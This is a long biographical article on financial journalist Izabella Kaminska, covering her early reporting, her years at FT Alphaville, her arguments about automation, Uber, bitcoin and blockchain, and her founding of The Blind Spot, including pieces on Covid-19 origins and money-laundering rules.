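# Izabella Kaminska: A Career in Financial Journalism, from FT Alphaville to The Blind Spot

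## Education and early reporting, 2001 to 2008

Izabella Kaminska is a financial journalist who founded and edits The Blind Spot, an independent publication on finance, markets and media. She started it in 2022 after 13 years at the Financial Times, where she edited FT Alphaville, the paper's markets and finance blog, from 2017. She was also senior finance editor at POLITICO Europe from February 2023 to the end of 2025, and she now works on The Blind Spot full time.

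### A history graduate in finance

Kaminska took a bachelor's degree in history at University College London and then a master's in journalism at the London College of Printing, now part of University of the Arts London. Her biographies differ slightly on the name of the first degree. MacroVoices, an investment podcast, lists it as Ancient History, while Top Traders Unplugged's *Izabella Kaminska*, a guest page on another investment podcast, gives it as History. An early post on The Blind Spot draws on Roman history, criticizing Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, over the emperor Diocletian.

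In an interview from about 2016 with the economist David Beckworth, Mercatus Center's *Izabella Kaminska on Blockchain Technology and the Economics of Star Trek*, Kaminska described her academic background as historical analysis and said her journalism master's had left her interested in how media create "popular movements or ideas". She mentioned this to explain how she covered blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind Bitcoin (a digital currency issued by a computer network without a central bank). She said she was not a technologist, so she looked at how people were promoting blockchain and concluded that much of the excitement came from banks that badly needed to look innovative. When Beckworth raised proposals to let everyone hold an account at the central bank, she pointed to the Soviet Union, where the state bank, Gosbank, had dominated lending, and said it "didn't end well"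 there.

Kaminska went into financial journalism partly because of the job market. She told Beckworth that she had always wanted a big book with all the answers in it, so she looked for a career in finding things out. For a while she considered becoming a police officer or "some sort of agent", until she realized that she was not very discreet. Her model was Kate Adie, the BBC war correspondent, and she planned to report general news. But general news jobs were scarce when she left university, while finance jobs were plentiful, and she figured that it would be easier to move from financial journalism to general news later than the other way around.

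By January 2025 she was giving a different reason. In MacroVoices' *Izabella Kaminska*, a podcast interview, she said she had spent most of her life avoiding politics, which she found "incredibly insufferable", and had ended up in finance because "markets don't lie" and the feedback is immediate. Both accounts can be true, but the earlier one is probably the better guide to what happened around 2001. Its unflattering detail makes it more believable, and in 2025 she was explaining to an audience of investors how she had come to work for a political publisher.

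### Warsaw, Azerbaijan, Kabul and BP

The Blind Spot's *About Us* has the fullest list of Kaminska's early jobs. She began in 2001 as a junior reporter on the Warsaw Business Journal, an English-language newspaper in Poland, and then spent time at the Caspian Business News in Azerbaijan. Poland had been under communist rule until 1989 and Azerbaijan had been a Soviet republic until 1991, so she learned to report on business in two countries where private business was still fairly new. The closest she came to Adie's line of work was in 2003, when she freelanced as a reporter in Kabul about two years after American-led forces drove the Taliban from power.

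In another early post on The Blind Spot, she compares reporting today with her time in Warsaw to show how far technology has changed reporters' work in the "20 odd years" since she started there. These postings may also explain her later fondness for Soviet comparisons, though this is a guess.

In 2004 she joined the oil company BP as an associate editor of Horizon, its internal magazine. This was her only early job outside the press.

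Kaminska then joined the graduate trainee scheme at Reuters, the news agency, though biographies disagree about the date. According to her own page, she completed the 2005 scheme. METACO, a digital-asset company that interviewed her for its podcast, dates her traineeship to 2004. Her own date is preferable, if only because she lists BP for 2004. But Roush (2021), in *Kaminska, editor of FT Alphaville, is departing*, an item on the trade site Talking Biz News, reports that after Reuters she spent one year at the price-reporting firm Platts and three at the television channel CNBC. She joined the FT in 2008, so those four years leave no room for a traineeship in 2005 unless they were rounded up.

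### Pricing gas at Platts

Kaminska covered the European gas market for Platts, a price reporting agency. Such agencies exist because much of the world's energy is sold in private deals, at prices that outsiders can't see. Each day, a gas-market reporter asks traders and brokers what they have bought and sold, at what price and for which delivery date. The reporter sets aside any deals that look unrepresentative and publishes a price for the day, usually with a note on what moved the market, such as a cold snap or a pipeline fault. Platts describes the process behind its American gas indexes in similar terms, starting with "collecting and evaluating trade data".

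According to *US gas price reporting drop raises questions about indexes*, thousands of market participants use the agencies' published prices because huge volumes of futures and other derivatives refer to them. These users include financial firms that would never handle physical oil. If companies stop reporting their deals, it becomes doubtful whether the benchmark still represents the market.

Another problem is that the people supplying the data have a financial stake in the reported price. Seth Freedman, who set guideline gas prices at the rival agency ICIS Heren, became a whistleblower over this. He took his concerns about certain trades to his employer, which passed them to the energy regulator Ofgem, and he then went in person to the Financial Services Authority. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Gas Market Price Rigging*, he said traders had told him that manipulation of gas prices was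 happening "on a regular basis". These were allegations about another firm, but they illustrate what a gas-price reporter has to watch for.

Kaminska's publication, The Blind Spot, has returned to the subject in *Like Libor All Over Again, But With TTF Gas Markets*, which covers how European Union officials were considering restructuring the way gas and power markets set prices. TTF is the Dutch trading hub whose price is Europe's main gas benchmark. Libor was an interest-rate benchmark that banks rigged by submitting false estimates of their own borrowing costs.

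### Live television at CNBC

She moved from Platts to CNBC in London to work on *Squawk Box*, the business channel's live morning programme. Cliffipedia's *Squawk Box Europe* lists the London edition as running for three hours from 7am UK time, so it is on air when the European stock markets open at eight. Producers on such programmes choose the stories, book the guests, brief the presenters and rearrange the running order whenever a company issues a profit warning or a price moves sharply. They do most of this during the broadcast, so presenter and producer have to think alike. Becky Quick, a host of the American edition, told Adweek that she and her producer were "connected at the hip and at the brain".

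Kaminska lists her title as senior producer on her own page. Roush called her an "associate producer" in 2021 and repeated the same wording in *Kaminska departs Politico to launch The Blind Spot* (Roush, 2026), so the later article adds no support. The titles differ in seniority, since an associate producer is usually fairly junior. A promotion would explain both titles, but none of these biographies mentions one. Her own page is the better authority on her job, though people tend to list the grandest title they held.

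MacroVoices credits CNBC and Reuters with giving Kaminska expertise in central banking, finance and markets, but she credits her next employer, the Financial Times, which she joined after about seven years of work. In *Welcome to the Blind Spot*, her 2022 launch post, she called it an honour "to learn my craft" there.

### FT Alphaville in 2008

Kaminska joined FT Alphaville, which had opened in October 2006 under its founding editor, Paul Murphy. Its name played on "alpha", the City of London's term for returns above the market benchmark. Accounts differ on whether the FT or Murphy made the first approach. According to *A look at the Financial Times' Alphaville blog*, an interview with Murphy for the blog's tenth birthday, Lionel Barber, then the FT's editor, brought him in to "start something noisy and finance-focused" online. Neil Collins, a former City editor of the Daily Telegraph, wrote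 in his Spectator column *My daily fix of Markets Live* (2008) that Murphy, then City editor of the Guardian, a paper nobody in the City read, went to the FT with a "half-baked idea" for a website. Collins had seen an early plan on paper and remembered it as mostly circles joined by lines.

Press Gazette, the British journalists' trade paper, reported at the launch that the service was for professionals in hedge funds, private equity and investment banking. It had three parts: an early-morning email called the 6am Cut, with a selection of financial news likely to affect the reader's day; a rolling blog of news and commentary; and Markets Live, a daily online discussion.

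Markets Live made the blog's name. At 11am every weekday, Murphy and Neil Hume, the FT's chief stock-market reporter, sat next to each other and typed, badly by Collins's account, and their conversation appeared within seconds on the screens of logged-in readers. They pasted in pieces of company results, made rude remarks about them, and added what the analysts thought. Readers, who had to register but could stay anonymous, commented live underneath and sent in information and terrible jokes. Bank analysts would have preferred to keep their research for clients, but they realised that somebody would email it to Murphy within minutes anyway. Anyone who missed the session could read the transcript. The format lasted until 8 November 2019, a run of 13 years and 18 days by Murphy's count (Climateer Investing, 2019).

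Murphy had expected an audience of private investors, reading at home or discreetly at work. Over several months of watching the comments, Collins saw that the commenters were professionals, who used the session to talk to one another and to try to beat Murphy to the news. He suspected that more would have joined in if they had not been afraid of their compliance departments.

The blog's readership is harder to establish. Collins put daily log-ins at between 12,000 and 20,000, with a peak of 60,000 during the crisis at Société Générale, the French bank that revealed huge losses from a rogue trader in January 2008. *FT.com builds on Alphaville success with Long Room launch*, a trade report from October 2008, credits the blog with 7.1 million unique users. That figure almost certainly covers the whole FT website, because a year later *'Aggressively expanding' FT Alphaville will stay free; could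 launch standalone iPhone app* gives the blog half a million unique users a month. The readership was small by the standards of the web, but loyal. FT.com's managing director, Rob Grimshaw, said that 80 per cent of page views came from returning users.

The financial crisis changed what readers came to Alphaville to read. The blog had started during a boom in company takeovers and had made them its beat. When the boom stopped in 2008, it moved to the credit markets, where the banks' losses were piling up. Collins singled out two young writers, Helen Thomas and Sam Jones, for writing confidently about SIVs and CPDOs, debt-funded investment structures that few people outside the banks had heard of. He was not sure they understood these structures, but he considered giving the impression that they did to be most of the job. Murphy said that traffic rose with each new emergency, including the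 troubles at the British lender Northern Rock and the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and then levelled off for a while.

In October 2008 the blog added a message board called the Long Room, named after a bar and restaurant on Throgmorton Street where City people used to swap gossip. Ponsford reported in *FT Alphaville recreates City pub with new discussion zone* that registered users could join virtual "tables", each with its own topic, or start one themselves, and could attach documents to their posts. FT journalists checked contributions before they appeared. Markets Live sessions were already drawing around 500 comments, and Grimshaw said readers wanted to carry on talking outside the sessions. Entry was free but by invitation, and he admitted that the board would be "a little bit clubby".

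Alphaville was part of a newspaper with a strict house style, but Murphy called the blog an "alter ego of the FT". The news pages had to make sense to every FT reader, while Alphaville's writers could assume that their readers worked in finance and discuss a disputed point in a narrow market without first explaining the market. Murphy also let them pursue fresh stories or "their own obsessions and interests". Readers were the main check on their work, since many knew more about a given subject than the writer and quickly pointed out mistakes.

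The blog stayed free to read while parts of the main site charged. Murphy wanted it free because blogging depended on linking to other people's work and having them link back, and he said in 2009 that advertising had covered its costs "from day one". A year earlier, Grimshaw had declined to say whether it made a profit. Collins thought the site's hardest problem was making money, because the obvious advertisers were the people Murphy spent his time criticising.

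Alphaville's freedom made it harder to work with the rest of the FT. Its writers could call on the paper's specialists, but Collins described the co-operation as patchy, since reporters with a scoop wanted to surprise rival papers the next morning and saw no reason to give it to a blog the day before. When Kaminska spoke to Beckworth about eight years after joining, the Alphaville desk was next to the commodities and markets desks but still kept its own editorial schedule, and its writers developed many of their ideas for posts in a private chat.

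## Reporter and editor at FT Alphaville, 2008 to 2022

Kaminska spent nine years as a reporter at FT Alphaville and four as its editor, by Roush's count. She took over as editor from Paul Murphy in 2017. She reported on central banks, money markets and commodities, and wrote FT columns on technology, finance and markets, but she was best known for her scepticism about digital currencies and technology companies. News of her departure came in November 2021, and she left early in 2022. Robin Wigglesworth succeeded her.

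In much of this work, she asked who was paying for a technology that people were excited about and who would end up with the gains.

### Robots and the people who own them

In 2012 American companies were making very large profits while unemployment stayed high, and some economists had begun to blame automation. Hern (2013), in *Robots coming over here, taking our jobs*, quoted an August 2012 post in which Kaminska wondered whether machines had raised the NAIRU, the unemployment rate below which inflation starts to rise. She suggested that the economy had perhaps become so productive that companies could not keep hiring without reducing their profits.

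She set out the fuller argument on 10 December 2012 in FT Alphaville's *The robot economy and the new rentier class*. A rentier lives on income from owning things, not from working. She argued that technology and people's unpaid work online were making many goods so cheap that sellers had to give them away. This hurt anyone who had invested in producing them, so established companies had more reason than ever to make things scarce again. Her main example was patents, including those held by firms that make nothing and live off the patents they own. In her view, the wealth from automation could have supported the people who had lost their jobs to it, but companies were using monopoly power to keep it for the owners of the machines and the inventions.

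The monopoly part came from the economist Paul Krugman, who was trying to explain why profits were high while interest rates were low. High profits normally encourage companies to borrow and expand, which pushes rates up. But a monopolist that expands has to cut its prices to sell the extra output, so it earns less on what it was already selling. It can therefore be very profitable and still have little reason to invest. Kaminska thought this explained the economy of the time perfectly. She added that falling prices make inequality worse, because savings buy more each year while debts get harder to repay.

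She took the idea much further in "Silicon Valley's God Complex", her essay in *Our work here is done* (Avent, Coppola and colleagues, 2014), a book from the British innovation charity Nesta. She imagined a company that owned every patent and resource and had no market share left to win. It would want worship instead of money, and it would hide the abundance it had created so that nobody could become a rival. She admitted that this was "a far-fetched tale". The essay also gives a history of the financial crisis, in which owners of old capital put their money into houses, commodities and takeovers from about 2000 because new technology threatened them. The theory is entertaining, but she gives almost no evidence that investors were thinking this way, and people buy houses in a boom for simpler reasons.

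Bruegel's *Blogs review* (2012), a digest of the debate, quoted the economist Brad DeLong, who saw no reason to expect more technological unemployment in the future than in the past. The rest of the decade supported his view on the number of jobs. American unemployment fell from nearly 8 per cent when Kaminska was writing to 3.5 per cent at the end of 2019, with inflation still at about 2 per cent. If machines had raised the NAIRU, inflation should have risen as unemployment fell that low.

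The other serious objection concerns the rentiers. The Adam Smith Institute, in *On the rise of the robots*, cited research finding that consumers get 97 per cent of the gains from innovation and entrepreneurs only 3 per cent. This partly follows from Kaminska's own premise, since goods that become free benefit the people who use them. But the 97 per cent is an average, and she was worried about the companies that manage to keep competitors out. Free search engines also don't help somebody who has lost a wage.

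Her question about ownership has held up better than her guess about unemployment. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, a summary of research for policymakers, lists American labour's declining share of income and reaches the similar conclusion that whether workers gain from new machines depends on who owns them. It recommends that workers own part of the robots that replace them. Kaminska returned to the subject of machines and jobs in 2026, this time looking at AI systems.

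### Who paid for cheap taxi rides

Uber charged customers less than their rides cost, and Kaminska thought this explained most of its success. Her best-known piece on the subject is "The taxi unicorn's new clothes" (a unicorn is a private start-up that investors value at more than $1 billion). DeLong (2016) posted a long extract from it in *Should-Read* on 2 December. She took her figures from Hubert Horan, a transport consultant. In the year to September 2015, Uber lost $2 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion, and Horan calculated that passengers were paying only 41 per cent of what their trips cost.

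On these figures, if a ride costs $10 to provide, the passenger pays about $4.10 and Uber's investors pay the other $5.90. Horan's percentage is revenue of $1.4 billion divided by the sum of revenue and losses, $3.4 billion. This probably exaggerates the subsidy a good deal, because Uber's revenue is mostly what it keeps after drivers take their share of the fare. According to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.8 billion, about a quarter of gross bookings, which are roughly what customers pay. If the proportion was the same in 2015, passengers paid about $5.6 billion for trips that cost $7.6 billion, which means the passenger on the $10 ride pays about $7.40 and the investors $2.60.

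The difference matters for the forecast. If customers pay 41 per cent of a company's costs, it has to more than double its prices to break even. If they pay 74 per cent, a price rise of about a third is enough, or less if the company also cuts drivers' pay.

Kaminska didn't expect Uber to manage even that, for reasons she explained most fully in an interview, spiked's *Uber and out* (2019). Taxi firms have always had tiny profit margins, and anybody who meets the licensing rules can enter the market. Uber was buying its market share with investors' money, which a rival could do too, and its app was easy to copy. Investors hoped that it would become a monopoly and then raise prices. But she had written in 2016 that people can always take a bus or walk, so they would leave once the fare exceeded what the convenience was worth to them. She didn't think self-driving cars would help either, because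 Uber's one real advantage was that it owned no cars, and a robot fleet would leave it with a huge number of them to buy, maintain and write down. She made a related point about Airbnb, that a hundred rooms scattered around a city need more cleaners and managers than a hundred rooms in one hotel.

The drivers were paying as well. One of Uber's first London drivers told her that he had formed a syndicate whose members jointly owned their cars, shared the insurance and kept the cars on the road 24 hours a day. Even so, when Uber raised its cut from 20 to 28 per cent, the syndicate's profits halved. The increase took another £8 from every £100 in fares, which implies that the syndicate's profit had been only £16 and fell to £8. Kaminska asked what hope a single driver had, and concluded that Uber was surviving on the naivety of its workers. DeLong guessed that the naivety of its investors was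 the larger factor.

Horan went further than she did. In Naked Capitalism's *Can Uber Ever Deliver?* (2016), part of a long series on the American finance blog, he wrote that Uber would need one of the greatest profit improvements in history just to break even. He later told ProMarket, the University of Chicago's site on competition, that Uber was "hopelessly uneconomic". When spiked asked Kaminska in 2019 whether Uber would ever make money, after it had lost $5.2 billion in a quarter, she said it was a bit early to tell, but she called the assumption that self-driving cars would make it profitable preposterous. By July 2022 the two were writing together, and Horan and Kaminska (2022), in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, criticised the Uber Files, a press investigation based on leaked company documents, for missing the uncompetitive economics behind Uber's lawbreaking.

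Uber now makes money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an operating profit of $1.4 billion under standard accounting rules, up 30 per cent on a year earlier, and trips rose 16 per cent to 4.1 billion. Horan's forecast was therefore wrong, as was Kaminska's argument that customers would leave before fares covered costs. She underrated the benefit of size. A large network has a car nearby more often and can sell meals to its existing riders. Szumski (2026), in *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, described this as a flywheel, although he still had concerns about the rides business.

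She was right about the margins, though. Uber's operating profit comes to 2.3 per cent of bookings, or about 34 cents a trip, including deliveries. She also accurately described how Uber grew, when few other journalists were looking at it. The blog Climateer Investing made that point in *A Serious Look At Some Potentially Large Risk Factors In Uber's Finances* (2016), and predicted she would take "a little victory lap" after two London drivers won a tribunal case over their employment status.

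### Bitcoin as a gift to central banks

Many of bitcoin's supporters wanted a currency that no central bank could control, but Kaminska thought they were doing the central banks' development work for free. In January 2014, Naked Capitalism's *How Bitcoin Plays Into the Hands of Central Bankers* reproduced long passages of her argument.

It begins with negative interest rates, which central banks use to push people into spending or investing. At a rate of minus 3 per cent, £100 in the bank becomes £97 after a year. Savers can avoid the loss by taking out banknotes, which keep their face value, and this limits how far below zero a central bank can go. If all money were electronic, there would be no banknotes to take out. The public would have hated a ban on cash, she wrote, but bitcoin had made digital money look private and rebellious, and its users had found and fixed the bugs. Savers could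 still escape into private coins, but their demand for these would encourage people to issue more until the market collapsed. Official electronic money would look good by comparison.

Naked Capitalism's readers argued about this at length. One objected that bitcoin has a capped supply and a global network, so it has nothing in common with money that a central bank can create at will. Yves Smith, who runs the blog, answered that Kaminska's point was about public acceptance, not the technology. Another reader had a better objection, asking how bitcoin would make people trust digital currency if it was going to end in a catastrophic collapse.

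Events have supported only part of her argument. The European Central Bank took its deposit rate below zero in June 2014 without abolishing cash. The rate never went lower than minus 0.5 per cent, which fits her view that banknotes limit how far rates can fall. Central banks also started work on their own digital currencies. But no large economy has abolished cash, and bitcoin has not collapsed for good, so the last two steps of her sequence haven't happened.

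### Blockchain and the cost of trust

Her simpler argument against blockchain was that most companies that adopted it didn't need it. In 2017 she complained that promoters were renaming old products, calling ordinary spread betting "tokenised investments". She explained her underlying reasoning in an interview with the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, *Izabella Kaminska on synthesising trust*, using an episode of the cartoon *South Park*. A boy called Cartman buys a theme park so that he can go on the rides without queueing. He needs staff, so he has to let in paying customers, who need more staff, and the queues soon return. She said decentralised finance does the same thing with middlemen. It removes a trusted bank and has to replace it with elaborate checks, and the more these cost, the more a customer saves by going back to a trusted bank.

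In *Occam's blockchain shaver*, Kaminska (2019) made fun of the management consultancy McKinsey for its changing views on blockchain. In December 2015 McKinsey had predicted rapid uptake in capital markets once some difficulties were resolved. In June 2018 it was still enthusiastic, pointing to $1 billion of venture capital in 2017 and more than 1,000 staff at IBM. By January 2019 it was reporting that evidence for a practical use at scale was "thin on the ground". Kaminska observed that McKinsey's main message and its caveat had swapped places.

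Some readers told her to give it time. One fairly pointed out that the first production versions of the main corporate systems were only about 18 months old, and that the collapse of Pets.com in 2000 hadn't stopped people from ever buying pet food online. She told another reader that blockchain was "not dead yet". By the time she spoke to Morozov, she felt that experience had settled the matter, since even central banks were building digital currencies with very little blockchain in them. She was mostly right about corporate projects, but the big exception is stablecoins, privately issued tokens that are meant to hold a fixed value, usually against the dollar. They run on blockchains, and they later became one of her specialities.

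### Changing her mind about bitcoin

Kaminska began to soften towards bitcoin while she was still editing Alphaville. She talked about "reconsidering crypto-assets" on the podcast Eurodollar University, where the discussion included bitcoin as a possible free-market alternative to government mandates for green energy. When Morozov interviewed her shortly before she left the FT, he asked about her change of heart.

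She said she stood by everything she had written about crypto and was still cynical about most of it. She still thought bitcoin was not sustainable, efficient or easy to use, but it had lasted, and she had come to think that efficiency was never the purpose. She now saw it as a "backup of last resort" in case wars, embargoes or technical breakdowns split the world's financial system, and as a check on authoritarian governments, which can cripple their opponents by cutting off their money. She admitted this "begrudgingly", and hoped people could keep trusting their governments and never need it. She opposed forcing it on anyone, and thought El Salvador had made a big mistake in adopting it as an official currency.

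This answers her old complaint about efficiency, or at least makes it less relevant, since a lifeboat can be slow and uncomfortable and still be worth having. It doesn't answer her complaint about intermediaries, because most people get in and out of bitcoin through exchanges, which have to identify their customers and block the ones that governments object to. When Morozov pressed her on this, she called it "an utter paradox" and worried that bitcoin had served as a bait and switch to lure people into digital money that the authorities can watch. She had argued something very similar in 2014. Much of her case depends on her hope that crypto might one day have territory of its own, like the medieval City of London, and no longer need the banks' permission.

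In March 2023, a year after leaving the FT, she went further on What Bitcoin Did, a podcast for bitcoin enthusiasts. In the episode *Why Mainstream Media is Failing Us with Izabella Kaminska*, she said that "there is no neutral money outside of Bitcoin at the moment". Her reason was that an economy needs a neutral asset to price everything else. With Morozov, she had suggested only that bitcoin could be a common unit between rival national currencies and could discipline offshore markets that nobody else regulates.

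The 2023 version is the weakest of her arguments for bitcoin. Bitcoin is neutral in the sense that no government issues it, but gold isn't any government's liability either. A measure of value also has to be reasonably steady, and bitcoin's price swings far more than the prices of most things people would want to measure with it. The backup argument is much better, because a backup only has to work when everything else has failed.

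### How readers judged her work

Her colleagues said goodbye with an article called "So long Izzy, we'll miss you", which was mostly a list of her best pieces. They praised her for spotting trouble early and for her references, which ranged from ancient Rome and Soviet planning to Tom Cruise films. Farewell articles tend to be kind, so outside opinions carry more weight. David Rosenthal, a computer engineer and persistent critic of cryptocurrency, reviewed the list on his blog in January 2022 and found that the pieces "still stand up remarkably well", especially those on cryptocurrencies. One reader of the McKinsey piece said he had told every blockchain entrepreneur who asked him for money to read her work first, and that none of them ever came back. Hern credited her as one of the first people to explain properly how much automation might change the economy. A contributor to Berlin Biennale's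 *Blockchain as Gosplan 2.0* learned from her articles how powerful the stories people tell about blockchain can be.

Rosenthal was praising Kaminska's scepticism, and he did not follow her when she changed her mind. In the comments under his post, he quoted a later article in which she argued that money-laundering rules made banking more expensive and excluded poor people, yet failed to stop a fraud as large as Wirecard. She also argued that a government could cut off its opponents by calling them terrorists. Rosenthal agreed that the label was dangerous, but thought it just as bad to make large-scale money laundering easier. He was still making the sceptics' case in *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025), a talk in which he told an investors' conference that much of what the audience had heard about the technology was gaslighting.

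## Founding The Blind Spot and joining POLITICO, 2022 to 2025

Kaminska launched The Blind Spot at the start of 2022 as a financial news service for stories that the rest of the press was missing. In her launch post, she wrote that she had loved her time at the FT, but that "strange centralising forces" were making large news organisations afraid to question consensus. She thought this was especially bad in finance, because investors lose money when asset prices adjust to facts that nobody wanted to mention.

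She told MacroVoices on 1 February 2022 that the problem "isn't specific to the FT" and blamed a bureaucratic caution that makes it hard to experiment at any large organisation. She compared her decision to leave with Brexit, saying that people had told the British to stay in the club and influence it from inside, but many Britons had concluded that they couldn't. She seems to have learned the same thing as an editor. In *Overcoming fear and favour in journalism*, published in The Blind Spot's early weeks, she wrote that people with power in name don't always have it in practice, and that people who are good at office politics often have more of it than people with good ideas.

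She gave few details of the stories the FT had turned down, so outsiders can't really check her complaint. Her main example was the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

### Where Covid-19 came from

Kaminska looked into the theory in 2021, while she was still at the FT. She published the results on her own site, The Blind Spot, on 20 March 2022 as *Spotlight on Biosecurity* (2022).

Most of the article is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to prepare for a dangerous strain before it appears in nature. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier infected ferrets with bird flu, took samples from the sickest animals, gave them to healthy ones, and repeated this many times. The method alarmed other virologists because it was so simple. One of them, Simon Wain-Hobson, told Kaminska that the promise of predicting the next pandemic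 flu had turned out to be "science fiction".

Her most useful reporting was on how the American government failed to stop this work. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for it. Four days later, an official warned the University of North Carolina that Ralph Baric's grant for research on bat viruses might include gain-of-function work, but added that, since the money was already awarded, "this pause is voluntary". Baric carried on, working with Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and in 2015 their team published a paper on a hybrid virus they had made. A university spokesman told Kaminska that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, had found that the work for this paper did not count as gain-of-function. Her FT colleague Kiran Stacey questioned the NIH and learned that the membership of the committee responsible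 was confidential.

She also showed that laboratory accidents are common. An American federal programme received 749 incident reports between 2009 and 2015, and 79 per cent of them involved human error.

This makes a leak possible, but it doesn't show that one happened. The closest known relative of the Covid-19 virus in the Spotlight article was a 96.3 per cent match, which leaves roughly 1,100 differences in a genome of about 30,000 letters. Kaminska reported that scientists considered it too distant to be the source. Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, told her he believed the virus was engineered, but he was arguing partly from China's secrecy, and a government can be secretive without having a leak to hide. She also reported Baric's view that the virus came from wild animals, and the August 2021 split among American intelligence agencies, of which one favoured a laboratory origin,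 four favoured an animal origin and three were undecided.

Nobody has yet established where the virus came from. In *Transcript of Matt Ridley's lecture at NIH*, the speaker who introduced the 2026 lecture acknowledged that uncertainty remains. Rasmussen argues in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* that the evidence, though incomplete, is consistent with a spillover from animals at a market in Wuhan.

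The subject was largely taboo in 2020. Kaminska put much of the blame on a letter that 27 scientists published in the Lancet that February, dismissing any connection with the Wuhan laboratory. One of them, Peter Daszak, ran an organisation that had funded work there, and the journal did not address the conflict of interest until June 2021. By then, MIT Technology Review (2021) was describing how news organisations were updating old articles that had called the idea a conspiracy theory, and President Biden had already ordered an intelligence inquiry. The interviews Kaminska dated in her article are from 2021, so the taboo was already breaking down while she was reporting, and at least two journalists at the FT were asking questions.

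In her launch post, Kaminska also gave a more mundane explanation, that there is more public information than any newsroom can read. Her example was a video of a 2011 NIH meeting, where a Wuhan scientist said China had no rules for identifying research that could also be used to make weapons. When somebody pointed her to it ten years later, it had been watched about 200 times.

### The launch plan

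Open Spot was her way of dealing with the unread information. Members of a lightly vetted crowd would search public material and flag anything that looked important. Journalists would then check the leads and ask the people accused for their side. She later called this a "financial Bellingcat model", after the investigative group that uses public videos, photographs and records. The division of labour is sensible because crowds are good at searching but bad at checking. However, checking is the slow and expensive part, and journalists would have more of it to do as the crowd found more leads.

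Kaminska paid for the launch herself, with no "mysterious deep-pocketed backers", and began selling subscriptions on Monday 7 February 2022. Readers could pay monthly or yearly, or buy a lifetime subscription that they could transfer to someone else for a small fee. The daily blog would be free with advertising. Paying readers would get the long investigations, called Spotlights, before everyone else, unless a suitable sponsor paid to make them free immediately. She also planned group chats for sharing links, a podcast with one believer and one sceptic, live market commentary from former traders, and a separate section for her more whimsical pieces, which readers could opt out of. This was meant to be the first half of a "stupidly ambitious" plan to reorganise information on the internet so that people could trust it again.

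Kaminska built a fair amount of what she had planned for The Blind Spot. In *Start-up diary*, an account of her first three and a half months, Kaminska (2022) listed a working website, a subscription system, a Discord chat community and a "solid early-stage subscriber base", though she gave no number. Contributors had also collected links about the war in Ukraine, which was close to the idea of Open Spot. The podcast was still on her to-do list, but The Blind Spot later introduced one called Leaked Lunch, with help from Paul Murphy, her old editor, and Dan McCrum of the FT. The live commentary became Spot Markets Live, which by early 2023 ran every Monday at 11am, the same hour as Alphaville's old Markets Live. Her co-founder and deputy editor, Dario Garcia Giner, had worked in business intelligence at the investigations firm Kroll.

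### What she learned as a founder

Kaminska had planned to write a comic diary about her mistakes. But Russia invaded Ukraine 17 days after subscriptions went on sale, and following the news took up all her time, so the first instalment didn't appear until May.

The invasion surprised her less than it did many people. Three weeks earlier, on MacroVoices, she had complained that the risk of a third world war was a taboo subject. She pointed out that it suited Putin to squeeze Europe's gas supply at the end of winter, when stocks were low and an attack was easiest. But she was wrong to think that NATO was likely to concede that Ukraine would never join.

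Many of her difficulties were ordinary ones for a new business. She found that partners' promises meant nothing until the deal was done, that friends were not always the best people to work with, and that lawyers could always find something else to worry about. Asking for business favours was "super awkward" because she might later have to write about the people she asked. She also concluded that every journalist benefits from an editor. The Spotlight on Covid-19 lends this some support, because in it she put the Pirbright laboratory in Wales when it is in Surrey.

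Her conclusions about money were gloomier. She had hoped subscriptions would keep her independent, but now she wrote that a subscription business "is not necessarily immune" to outside influence, that advertising is sometimes more honest, and that a founder is still at the mercy of her funders. She had suspected this from the start, and had told MacroVoices that a journalist is always under somebody's thumb, even if only the readers'. The diary doesn't describe any subscriber or backer trying to influence her, so it is hard to say how much she learned from experience. But the worry is reasonable, because a publication that sells dissent from the consensus risks disappointing its customers whenever the consensus is right. She still thought readers should provide as much of the money as possible, since the alternatives were worse.

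Kaminska also changed her mind about the entrepreneurs she used to write about. She said she had learned more about business since February than in 22 years as a financial journalist, because journalists on a steady salary never face the trade-offs that founders do. A founder without private wealth is under constant pressure to give up her standards to survive. She also has to exaggerate to raise money, which is an uncomfortable skill for a reporter to learn. Kaminska thought that journalists who had never started a business held entrepreneurs to unrealistic standards.

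She didn't take back her old articles. She still believed sceptical coverage could save investors from paying for bad ideas, and added, "I wrote those stories." She seems right to stand by them, because knowing what a founder goes through may make a journalist fairer about motives, but it would not have changed the calculations in her work on Uber.

### Money-laundering rules and the right to a bank account

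One of the first arguments Kaminska published on The Blind Spot, in *The FATF recognises its human rights blind spot*, was about the rules that make banks identify their customers and look out for dirty money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards for these rules. When the article appeared in February 2022, Justin Trudeau's government in Canada had just told banks to freeze accounts connected with protests against vaccine rules.

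She argued first that a small account costs a bank nearly as much to check as a large one but earns it far less. Banks therefore have a reason to turn away poor customers and people without the right papers. Meanwhile, she wrote, Wirecard, a German payments company, had run a multi-billion-dollar laundering operation unchecked. The checks depend on what people tell the bank, so they do little against a company that can supply false information and has powerful friends in the state.

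She then turned to terrorism. Banks have to cut off people who finance it, so a great deal depends on who counts as a terrorist. The American legal definition of terrorism includes crimes that are dangerous to human life and appear intended to influence the government by intimidation. The American Civil Liberties Union had warned that this was broad enough to cover some activities of Greenpeace and protesters against the World Trade Organization. Kaminska imagined that a government that wanted to get rid of a popular movement could send in agents to start violence, have the movement classed as terrorist, and cut off the money of everyone involved, including its peaceful political wing.

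Her main objection was that a government bypasses due process when it freezes the accounts of a whole movement. It treats every member as guilty without a court considering what each of them did, as one would have to if the police arrested them.

The FATF had already admitted some of this. Cenfri's *The FATF standards and the unintended consequences* (2021) lists the four problems it was studying: banks dropping whole groups of customers, financial exclusion, the suppression of non-profits and threats to human rights. But the FATF thought these problems arose because countries applied its standards badly. *Good Intentions*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, similarly notes that many cases seem to arise where governments ignore the FATF's advice to match their measures to the risk. Kaminska thought that rules this vague invite abuse, even if most governments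 mean well.

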